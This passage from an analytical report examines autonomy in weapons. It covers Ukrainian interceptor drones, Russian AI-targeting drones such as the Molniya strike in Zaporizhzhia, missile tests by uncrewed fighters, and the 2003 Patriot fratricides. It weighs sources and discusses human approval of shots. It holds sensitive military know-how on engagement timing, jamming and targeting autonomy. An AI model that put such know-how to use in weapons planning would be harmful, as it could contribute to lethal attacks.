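| Choosing which drone to attack | A person | A person |
| Flying to it | The pilot, by hand | Software |
| Finding it on camera | The pilot | Software, sometimes before the pilot sees it |
| Approving the attack | A person | A person, with one command |
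| The last seconds | The pilot, or software that holds a marked target | Software |

The headline on Fedorov's announcement was that drones were shooting down Shaheds "autonomously", but the remaining 5 percent includes selecting the target and approving the attack, so the system would probably be semi-autonomous under the US definitions.

The timing of the operator's approval also matters. In Fedorov's description, the operator gives the order before the target appears on the drone's camera. The operator therefore approves a radar track, much like a pilot firing an AIM-120, and the drone then attacks whatever its software recognises as a Shahed near that position. With the P1-Sun Long, the operator confirms after the target appears on camera, and can still notice if it is the wrong one.

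### How often it works

President Zelenskyy said in late 2025 that interceptors succeeded over 60 percent of the time on average. By the military's count, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, about one for every four flights. Both figures could be right if many crews launched and never found a target, or if Zelenskyy counted only interceptors that reached one. Even if each kill took four $5,000 interceptors and none were reusable, Ukraine would spend about $20,000 to destroy a $35,000 drone.

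Some reported success rates are higher. A photo caption in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, mentions rates of up to 95 percent with AI assistance but gives no source. Hvozdyar's figure of up to 90 percent seems to be the share of Shaheds that all of Ukraine's defences stop together, since it matches the General Staff's rate for conventional drones. None of these figures comes from a comparison of manual and software-guided interceptors against the same kind of target, so they don't show how much the software helps. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* notes that almost all public information on the automated system's kill rate comes from Ukrainian officials.

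### Less time for the pilot

A rough calculation helps explain why the jets push crews towards automation. Suppose an interceptor flying at 300 km/h is 2 km behind a Shahed flying at 180 km/h. It closes at 120 km/h and catches up in a minute, which gives the pilot time to study the shape on the screen, ask the command post about it and break off the attack if necessary.

A jet drone flying at 400 km/h would outrun the same interceptor. The interceptor would have to meet it head-on, with the two closing at about 194 metres a second. A pilot who first sees the jet at 600 metres has about three seconds, hardly enough to steer, let alone check what the object is. Faster interceptors make the chase easier but do little to give the pilot more time to look.

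Jet drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

Larger numbers of drones also leave operators less time for each decision. SkyFall, which makes the P1-Sun, told the *New York Times* that it could build 50,000 interceptors a month and that the main problem was a shortage of trained operators. Another Ukrainian company, Aero Center, has been developing ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptors run by two people, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*. The interceptors would launch automatically when the system detects a threat, and an operator would give the final command to destroy it. If 64 attack drones arrived over five minutes, each operator would have to approve 32 interceptions, with less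 than ten seconds for each.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators nearly always come under pressure to defer to the machine. His criticism is fair for ten-second approvals, but the harm from deferring depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. About a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are decoys made of foam and plywood. Mistaking one for a Shahed wastes a few thousand dollars, while mistaking a Ukrainian helicopter for a Shahed may kill its crew. It would be sensible to let the software work fast where no friendly aircraft are flying and to keep a slower human check where some might be.

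### When the link fails

Jamming is the other pressure towards automation. A pilot usually steers an attack drone at the front by live video, and CSIS counts three to six people involved in one such strike: the pilot, someone watching sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. All of them depend on a radio link. If jamming, distance or a hill breaks it, most drones crash or drift off course. Even without jamming, a drone diving at a target near the ground can lose radio contact in its last seconds, when the pilot's steering matters most.

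Somebody has to decide in advance what the drone will do if its link fails. It can abandon the attack, in which case the crew loses the drone and has to send another, or it can finish the attack alone, in which case nobody can stop it. If jamming breaks half of a unit's links close to the target, drones that can finish alone would roughly double the number of completed attacks for the price of a small computer on each drone, which a commander who is short of drones will find hard to refuse.

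A drone that completes its attack without a pilot may be following a target the pilot marked, or it may be choosing one itself. Suppose a pilot marks a truck from 500 metres away and then loses the link. At 100 km/h, the drone arrives 18 seconds later. The pilot has looked at that particular truck, and the same people are almost certainly still around it. But if the truck drives behind trees, the software could pick up a different vehicle on the other side, causing an unintended engagement.

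If the crew sends the drone out with no link, to fly for ten minutes and attack any truck it finds in a certain area, nobody has seen the truck that it hits. The crew has chosen only a category of target and an area, as the user of a radar-hunting Harpy does. Whether the drone hits a military target then depends on how well the software recognises trucks and on whether any of the trucks there belong to civilians.

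As with Anduril's Altius, a drone that follows marked targets and one that chooses its own can have the same hardware. A software update could therefore turn the first kind into the second, and wreckage alone may not show which kind a drone was.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media. The outlet adds that the country has no official framework for autonomous weapons. Major Danylo Polozhukho of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told *New Scientist* that his unit's drones can lock on and follow a target over the last few metres, but that a person always gives the order.

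### Russian drones with links, missiles and recognition software

Changes to Russia's drones have increased human control in some cases and reduced it in others. Ukrainian specialists have reported since 2025 that some Shaheds carry cameras and radio modems, so an operator can watch the video and steer. Such a Shahed is a crude version of Delilah, since an operator can likewise check the target late in the flight.

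Some of Russia's drones also appear able to shoot back. According to Military Times, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote in January 2026 that some carried air-to-air missiles. He follows Russian drones closely, but he works for one side in the war. It is unclear who decides to fire these missiles, though presumably an operator does so over the video link. That would be a much simpler version of what the makers of uncrewed fighters are attempting.

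The evidence for onboard target recognition is stronger, because Ukrainian investigators have taken the computers apart. They found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars, in four families of Russian weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. These include the V2U, a loitering munition in use since February 2025, and an upgraded Shahed called the MS001. Ukrainian intelligence thinks the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain photos because Ukraine jams satellite navigation so effectively, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Jamming has therefore affected how the drone navigates as well as how it chooses targets.

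Finding a capable computer in a drone doesn't show that the computer chose the targets. CSIS gives differing accounts of how autonomous the drones are. It writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia's V2U coming closest, but later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The two statements are compatible only if the first uses a much stricter standard, which requires the drone to plan its own route and method of attack as well as choose a target.

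### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya, a small mass-produced fixed-wing drone, killed three people near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that no person was controlling the drone:

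- It flew in a group of about six, and none of them was sending radio signals.
- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside, without encryption. They could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said listed the kinds of objects that the drone had learned to attack.

The missing antennas alone prove little, since a drone on a programmed route doesn't need any, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is more important evidence, but its interpretation comes from Ukrainian experts. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the reporters' photographs were its own, but the wreckage the reporters saw came from other drones of the same type. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, said this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian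 drone killing civilians if the findings hold up.

According to the investigators, people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. Its software was then meant to choose a target at the station, probably the propane tanks. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The deaths are weak evidence about whether software will pick the wrong target, the danger that critics of autonomous weapons stress most. The drone killed three people because somebody sent it to a petrol station in a city and because it flew into a building on the way. A pilot with a video feed might well have seen the building or the people and turned away. But pilots also crash drones into buildings, and a pilot willing to attack the propane tanks might not have cared who was nearby.

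According to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*, Fedorov told the *New York Times* that Ukraine had also spent months testing a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, without civilian casualties. There is little reason to doubt that the tests happened, since he is a minister speaking on the record about his own forces. His claim about casualties is harder to accept, because a drone without a communications link sends back no video of what it hit.

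### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 the British magazine *New Scientist* reported an earlier Ukrainian test in which drones attacked people. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the founder of Aero Center, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, a military unit had launched ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched for and attacked targets with no link and no video. He said that in this mode "everything it sees will be killed".

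Crews then flew ordinary drones over the area to check the results, and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". He said this was a single trial and nobody had used the technology more widely.

Very little of this is confirmed. Kokhanovskyy wasn't present, he didn't name the unit, no recording of the attack exists, and the defence ministry didn't answer *New Scientist*'s questions, according to Inshe TV's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026). As of August, his statements were the only evidence. He also makes automated weapons for a living, although Aero Center reportedly had no part in the test.

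Even if Kokhanovskyy reported the test accurately, his account has a weakness, because the observers saw bodies and a truck only afterward and inferred that the ten drones had hit them. Artillery and piloted drones were killing soldiers in that area every day, so supporting the inference would take pictures from shortly before the launch, and nobody has mentioned any. The setting is also slightly odd. Summaries of the report place the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's big counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counter-attack, or the date may be wrong.

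The claim is still plausible, since the technology existed by then and a unit could have tried it without telling the ministry. But reports have stated it with more certainty as it spread. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako in Small Wars Journal, kept the qualifier "if confirmed", while by August Tom's Hardware was presenting the killings as fact. Claims about the Kargu-2 in Libya changed in a similar way.

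Kokhanovskyy said Ukrainian officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*.

### Attacking people and attacking drones

The case for relaxing Ukraine's rules is much stronger for interceptors than for quadcopters that hunt soldiers. A large drone that crosses the front at night and heads for Kyiv is hostile whatever it does next, and it carries no one who could surrender or be killed. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so little besides its own drones and aircraft could be mistaken for a Shahed. If no one shoots the drone down, it will probably hit something.

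A soldier on the ground may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law of war forbids attacking him in either case. The person on camera may also be a medic or a civilian. Software trained to recognise human shapes can find a person, but whether that person is a lawful target depends mostly on behaviour and context. In 2023 the State of Palestine warned UN negotiators that a system might associate "all military-aged males with combatancy", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. There is usually less hurry too, since a pilot can often look at the same trench again a few minutes later. Defenders of autonomy would answer that the pilot can't look at all if the enemy is jamming the link.

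The drones that Kokhanovskyy described apparently didn't try to make such distinctions, so their users had to be sure that only Russian soldiers were in the area. A commander may well know who will be in a few hundred metres of front line over ten minutes, and know it much better than a Harpy user knows who is in a large patrol area after five hours. But some civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in 2024, and a Ukrainian soldier who strayed into the area would have looked much like a Russian one to the software.

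The argument for interceptors also depends on the sky being nearly empty. Zelenskyy said Ukrainian teams shot down Shaheds in several Middle Eastern countries in 2026, according to UNIAN. Airliners and allied jets fly there, so a rule that works over Kharkiv could be reckless near a Gulf airport. An interceptor's small charge makes a mistake less deadly than one with a Patriot, but could still bring down a light aircraft or helicopter.

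### Guns that aim themselves

Six seconds of warning is too little for most gunners, and both Ukraine and the United States have turned to computer-aimed guns. By October 2026, Ukraine had more than a dozen robotic anti-aircraft turrets near Kyiv that use computer vision against jet drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

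In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected a similar system called Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and other aerial threats and automatically aims a firearm at them. Elliot Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, cites it in JURIST as an example of autonomous weapons that already exist, but under the US definitions it is semi-autonomous if a Marine decides whether to shoot each drone, and autonomous if it shoots at whatever it classifies as a drone.

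The automatic mode is easier to justify for a gun than for most weapons. The gun covers a small area around a fixed position, its crew can know fairly well what should be flying there, and someone nearby can switch it off between bursts. But its bullets reach their target in only a second or two, so nobody can take back a burst fired at a friendly drone or helicopter, and when the gun fires over a city, the rounds that miss fall on the city.

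## Uncrewed fighters that fire missiles: Kizilelma, Ghost Bat and YFQ-44A

Ukraine's interceptor drones attack uncrewed targets, and their operators' worst mistake would be to hit a friendly aircraft. Uncrewed fighters carry the same air-to-air missiles as crewed fighters, and air forces want them to shoot down crewed aircraft as well. Between November 2025 and July 2026, Turkey, Australia and the United States each test-fired a missile from an uncrewed fighter.

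### Three test firings

Turkey's Kizilelma was the first of the three to fire a missile at a flying target. On 29 November 2025, off Sinop on the Black Sea coast, a prototype hit a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided Gökdoğan missile. *A New Chapter in Aviation History!* (2025), an announcement by the manufacturer, Baykar, reports that the Kizilelma's own radar had found and tracked the target, and Janes gives the same sequence.

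Baykar named the generals and executives who watched from F-16s flying alongside, but did not say who approved the shot. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026), a commentary from an Australian security think tank, says someone aboard one of the F-16s most likely approved it. An operator on the ground seems at least as likely, since ground crews fly Baykar's other armed drones. A person probably did give permission, because few companies would let a prototype decide when to fire with the head of the air force flying next to it.

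A US Predator drone fired an air-to-air missile at an Iraqi fighter in December 2002 and missed, and the fighter shot it down. The Strategist was therefore wrong to write that no uncrewed aircraft was previously known to have fired such a missile, and Baykar's announcement was wrong to claim that no other uncrewed aircraft had been able to. Baykar's narrower claim that no uncrewed fighter had previously destroyed a jet-powered target with a missile made for use beyond visual range seems right.

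Australia's turn came on 8 December 2025, over the Woomera range in South Australia. An MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian division designed, flew with two crewed aircraft: an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner-sized radar plane. Boeing (2025) described the sequence:

1. The three aircraft took off from separate places.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the Ghost Bat.
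3. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, a jet-powered drone, and all three aircraft shared the data.
4. The Ghost Bat moved into position.
5. The E-7A gave permission, and the Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 that destroyed the target.

Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, head of the Australian air force, gave much the same account in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). So one crew identified the target and another approved the attack. But Boeing called the test an "autonomous weapon engagement", which many readers would take to mean that nobody approved the attack.

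Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* noted that neither Boeing nor the Australian military would say whether the Ghost Bat could have found the target without help. Photographs from the trial don't show the infrared sensor that some Ghost Bats carry in the nose, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

In the American test, which the US Air Force announced on 15 July 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", one that existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, that the missile was inert. An Anduril vice president said in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, that the company's Lattice software took in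 a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired.

New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* credits the drone with much more than Anduril does, including seeking out and locking on to the target. Anduril's account is more believable, because there was no object in the sky for a radar to find and a company that sells autonomous systems has little reason to understate what its software did.

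| | Kizilelma | Ghost Bat | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the target | The drone's own radar | The Super Hornet crew | Nobody: the software received a simulated track |
| Who approved the shot | Not public, probably a person | An operator aboard the E-7A | A human operator |
| What the missile hit | A jet-powered target drone | A jet-powered target drone | Nothing, since the target was simulated |

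In November 2026 the other American type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target. According to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026), it was the first US uncrewed fighter to launch a missile from an internal bay, which makes an aircraft harder to see on radar.

The Australian team went from idea to shot in nine months, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), so launching a missile from a drone is evidently not the difficult part. None of the tests required telling an enemy jet from a friendly one, which the pilot over Kuwait failed to do. The Turkish and Australian testers had launched the target themselves, and the American test had no physical target. The tests are good evidence that the links and launch equipment work, but not of how well a person or a machine would make that distinction.

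### Software that flies the fight

In a crewed fighter, the pilot flies the aircraft and usually decides when to fire. In an uncrewed fighter, software can do all the flying while a person approves each shot. Most of the American research so far has been about the flying.

DARPA began with a competition in simulators, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams wrote software to fly simulated F-16s in dogfights, fights close enough for the pilots to see each other. The teams first flew against five programs from a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, according to Host, in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. After two earlier rounds, the finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew in a virtual reality simulator, in five straight dogfights (DARPA, 2020). It won all five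 in under two minutes, according to Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*.

The result is weaker evidence about real combat than the score suggests. According to Aviation Today (2020), a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event called the program's aim "superhuman" but warned that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which no one has in a real fight. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the program also had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. A program that ignores the risk of collision has an advantage in a simulator, but its developers could not allow it to fly that way in the air.

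Test flights began in December 2022 with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. According to the U.S. Air Force, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to DefenseScoop (2024). If that was their combined speed, they were a little over one second from colliding. No one on the ground could approve a turn in that time, so the software can fly such passes only if it manoeuvres without approval.

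GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* reported that safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over, and that the military did not announce who won. The flights show that such software can manoeuvre close to a crewed jet without an accident, but not that it fights better than a pilot. DARPA also had test pilots fly small jet trainers to measure how much they trusted software to handle a dogfight while they managed a wider battle. A pilot who trusts the software too little will watch the dogfight and neglect the wider battle, and one who trusts it too much won't notice when it goes wrong.

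By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights, and DARPA was turning to combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. This is a large change for the software. In a dogfight, it has to outfly an opponent whose position is fairly clear. At long range, it has to work with other aircraft and rely on tracks that may be late, wrong or mislabelled, so it would not have the perfect information that Heron's program had.

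The US Navy tried a simple version on 11 December 2025 off California. Hivemind, a program by Shield AI, flew two target drones, and a simulated F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The drones responded as ordered, according to Southern Maryland News Net. Hivemind first flew a YFQ-44A in February 2026 and handled changes to the mission during the flight (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*).

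In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit. The pilot sent broad tactical instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, tasks or software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The test probably shows that a pilot can pass orders to one drone while flying a jet. Outsiders cannot tell how broad the orders were.

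On 26 October several uncrewed fighters flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced the flight in November without giving the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Turkey had flown two Kizilelmas in close formation under autonomous control the previous December.

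Shield AI hopes the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would help developers fix mistakes quickly, but a pilot who has learned over several weeks when to trust a drone may find that it behaves differently after an update.

### What "pilot-defined parameters" could cover

The U.S. Air Force's announcement of the YFQ-44A firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements that seem to conflict. It says that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", but it also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

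They fit together if the person decides whether to attack and the software handles the steps that follow. Those steps presumably include moving into position, passing target data to the missile and releasing it at a suitable moment. The Air Force hasn't published a list, and "parameters" could cover very different orders:

- **One aircraft.** "Attack this track within the next minute, but don't cross the border." The pilot has chosen the target, and the software chooses only the moment.
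- **One group.** "Attack two of the four aircraft in this formation." The software chooses which two. US policy accepts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a target group, so the order would still count as semi-autonomous.
- **One area.** "Attack any hostile aircraft in this box for the next ten minutes." The software now chooses the targets, much as a Harpy chooses a radar.

A pilot defines the parameters in every case. The promise that a person decides on each release clearly rules out the order covering an area, but whether it allows the order covering a group depends on what the Air Force counts as a decision.

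The timing of the approval matters too. Boeing says the Ghost Bat moved into position before it received permission, while Anduril says the YFQ-44A fired after the operator gave the order. If a drone needs a minute to get into position after approval, its target can travel 15 km, and the operator's information about what is near the target goes out of date. The Air Force hasn't said whether the order expires or whether the drone requests approval again before firing.

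The US has no general ban on autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas explained the operator's role by citing "standard US combat protocol, which forbids autonomous weapon release". The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before fielding. The Air Force's statement that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" is a principle of one programme, collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the service's name for its uncrewed fighters. It is a serious public commitment, but the Air Force could abandon it without a change in the law. A drone that chose its own targets would then presumably need the review.

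### One supervisor, several aircraft

The US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready uncrewed fighters by 2032 and about 1,000 in all. It wants more than 150 of the first generation before the end of the decade, and gave Anduril and General Atomics production contracts in June 2026. It has requested about $2.37 billion for 2027 to buy and develop the aircraft, plus $150 million to prepare for purchases in 2028.

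Australia's minister for defence industry, Pat Conroy, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, each at about a tenth of the price. At that ratio and price, giving every drone the full attention of its own remote pilot would not be feasible, or would at least remove much of the reason for buying the drones.

In June 2025, a single operator aboard an E-7A controlled two real Ghost Bats and a simulated one in a mission against an airborne target, according to Boeing (2025). Boeing called the trial a success but published nothing about the operator's workload. An E-7A operator sits at a console beside colleagues and can consult the plane's large radar while someone else flies. The F-22 pilot in the October test directed only one drone but also had to fly.

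When a drone asks for permission to fire, its supervisor can check several things, given time:

- who or what labelled the track as hostile
- whether the aircraft has answered an IFF query
- where it came from and how it has been flying
- whether friendly or civil aircraft are close to it
- whether somebody else is already attacking it

The supervisor cannot check how the drone's software arrived at the track, and cannot see the target beyond visual range. If only the drone's radar detects the target, the supervisor's display repeats what the drone reported, so studying it longer adds little. In the Ghost Bat test, by contrast, the Super Hornet crew and the E-7A's radar could in principle have corrected each other.

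Suppose these checks take 20 seconds per track. A supervisor of one drone can perhaps manage that during a fight. If four drones send queries about four different tracks at once, the last answer comes after 80 seconds, even if the supervisor does nothing else, including flying. Answering all four within 20 seconds leaves five seconds for each, which is enough to notice an obvious error, such as a track in an airline corridor, but not to question a plausible label.

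### Does waiting lose the fight?

According to The Strategist, Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary until January 2025, has acknowledged that Western air forces would find it hard to keep supervising their combat aircraft if opponents had fully autonomous ones. The argument is that waiting for human approval to fire gives a head start to an opponent whose aircraft don't have to wait, which may decide the fight.

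The value of the head start depends on distance. Suppose four drones and four enemy aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 250 metres a second. When they are 100 km apart, all four enemy aircraft fire missiles that average 1,000 metres a second and reach the drones after 80 seconds. The drones carry the same missiles, whose seekers switch on 20 km from the target. Before firing, the drones wait for one supervisor, who takes 20 seconds over each request.

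| Drone | Approval arrives after | Distance at launch | Its missile's seeker switches on after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 90 km | 76 seconds |
| 2 | 40 seconds | 80 km | 88 seconds |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 70 km | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 80 seconds | Never fires | Never |

Drone 1 loses little by waiting. Its missile is already homing by itself when the enemy's missile arrives, so both aircraft may be lost, which is a poor exchange for the side whose aircraft had a pilot. Drone 3 is destroyed 20 seconds before its missile's seeker switches on, so the missile may miss unless another aircraft takes over sending it updates. Drone 4 never fires its missile.

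In this example, most of the damage comes from the queue for human approval rather than the approval itself. With a supervisor for each drone, or one approval for the whole enemy formation, all four drones would be in the same position as drone 1. However, the example understates the disadvantage of waiting. Real opponents can fire and turn away, and a missile launched 20 seconds later then has to chase them. An aircraft under attack may also have to dodge instead of shooting.

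The argument is much stronger at close range. A heat-seeking missile fired head-on from 5 km arrives in about five seconds, which is too short for anyone to make a careful check. But the supervisor could identify one enemy aircraft at 50 km and approve an attack on it, then let the software fight that aircraft and choose when to shoot. A person would still be choosing the target, as long as the software didn't lose the aircraft in a turn and start tracking another one.

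No one has publicly shown the opponent that the argument assumes, either. Baykar comes closest to a stated plan. According to The Strategist, it wants Kizilelmas eventually to patrol and intercept by themselves in designated airspace. The Strategist says this may mean zones where anything in the air is a permitted target. That could work in a war over empty sea, but not over the crowded Gulf.

**Misidentification** is the most obvious objection to firing without approval. Supporters of autonomy can fairly answer that people approved all three shots over Kuwait, and that software would always send an IFF query. But a friendly jet with a broken transponder would give software no better evidence than it gives a person. A fault in shared software could also make every drone in a formation fire on friendly jets at the same moment, whereas the one confused pilot over Kuwait took up to 15 minutes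 to shoot down three aircraft. The people who send the drones out have a legal duty to take precautions in attack, so they would need some reason to think such a failure unlikely. Mock dogfights can't provide that reason, but exercises with many crewed aircraft might. Both American types are due to join one such exercise, Emerald Flag, in December 2026.

The Air Force promises that an operator keeps command "at all times", but no one can guarantee that when an enemy is jamming the link. If a drone must have approval to fire, one that has lost its link can only go home, keep flying its mission without shooting, or act on approval it already has. An air force that relies on constant approval may therefore find that much of its fleet can't shoot when it matters most, so commanders will be tempted to approve more in advance. Advance approval would preserve most of the human decision if it covered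 one identified aircraft and lapsed after a minute, but very little if it covered everything in an area until the fuel ran low.

**Escalation** worries people most in a crisis that hasn't yet become a war. On 7 May 2025, Pakistan's air force chief kept his fighters on the defensive until India had carried out its strikes, then ordered them to attack. Uncrewed fighters on patrol could follow such an order only if someone had foreseen the situation and could still communicate with them. If both sides' aircraft automatically fired on anything that crossed a line, a navigation error could start a battle before either government knew about it.

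Uncrewed aircraft may also help keep a crisis from escalating, because shooting one down kills no crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Such restraint would have been much less likely if the drone had fired first and killed a pilot.

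## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air forces promise that a person will approve every shot from their uncrewed fighters. The US Army has had to keep a similar promise since the 1980s, when it fielded Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system that can either wait for its crew's approval or fire by itself while the crew watches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one ten days apart, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar. Much is known about what the crews saw when they fired, because both governments investigated, a reporter was travelling with one of the units, and an Army psychologist later studied the causes.

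### How a Patriot battery works

A typical battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. An officer and an assistant sit side by side in the station, each with a radar screen. The system records each object the radar detects as a track, and software classifies the track by how it flies. The system analyses factors including speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The software may label a track as an aircraft, ballistic missile, cruise missile or anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The soldiers see a symbol for each track and can send an IFF query or call up more data.

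Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work with Army air defences as an engineering psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a soldier has to authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a soldier stops it. A soldier can also abort a missile in flight. In US terms, Patriot in automatic mode is a supervised autonomous weapon.

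Hawley writes that the automatic mode also gives the crew few points at which to influence the software's decisions, short of stopping them.

### Why ballistic missiles push towards automatic fire

The contractor's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies at that altitude, and a wasted interceptor would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley took part in early studies that found Patriot's software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

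Ballistic missiles changed that. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ones, which leave the crew very little time. Suppose a missile falls towards a battery at 1,000 metres a second and the radar detects it 100 km away. The crew wants to hit it at least 20 km out, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there. The missile reaches that point after 80 seconds, so the crew has to fire within 60. That is enough time for a quick check of one missile, but if six arrive together, there are only ten seconds for each, and somebody also has to assign interceptors and time the launches. The numbers are round, but the example shows why Hawley thinks people cannot take a direct part in every step.

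Patriot crews used the automatic mode in combat against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991. President George H. W. Bush told employees of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review. A congressional inquiry later put the share shot down below 9 percent, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

The Army still came away confident in the automatic mode. Hawley says it then reduced its crews' training and experience, assuming that less capable operators could run a more capable system. He wrote a paper warning against this in 1992, but it had no effect.

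There had been other warnings that Patriot crews might fire on friendly aircraft. In a 1988 exercise with IFF and radio jammed, crews "fired on" friendly jets that strayed into their zone half the time, according to UPI (2003). With IFF working, the rate fell to 6 percent. In 1991 the batteries were under "weapons hold" orders, which restricted their fire, and they hit no allied aircraft.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

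At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado bomber was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It had just started its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet (5.5 km), killing the pilot and the navigator. The fullest account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

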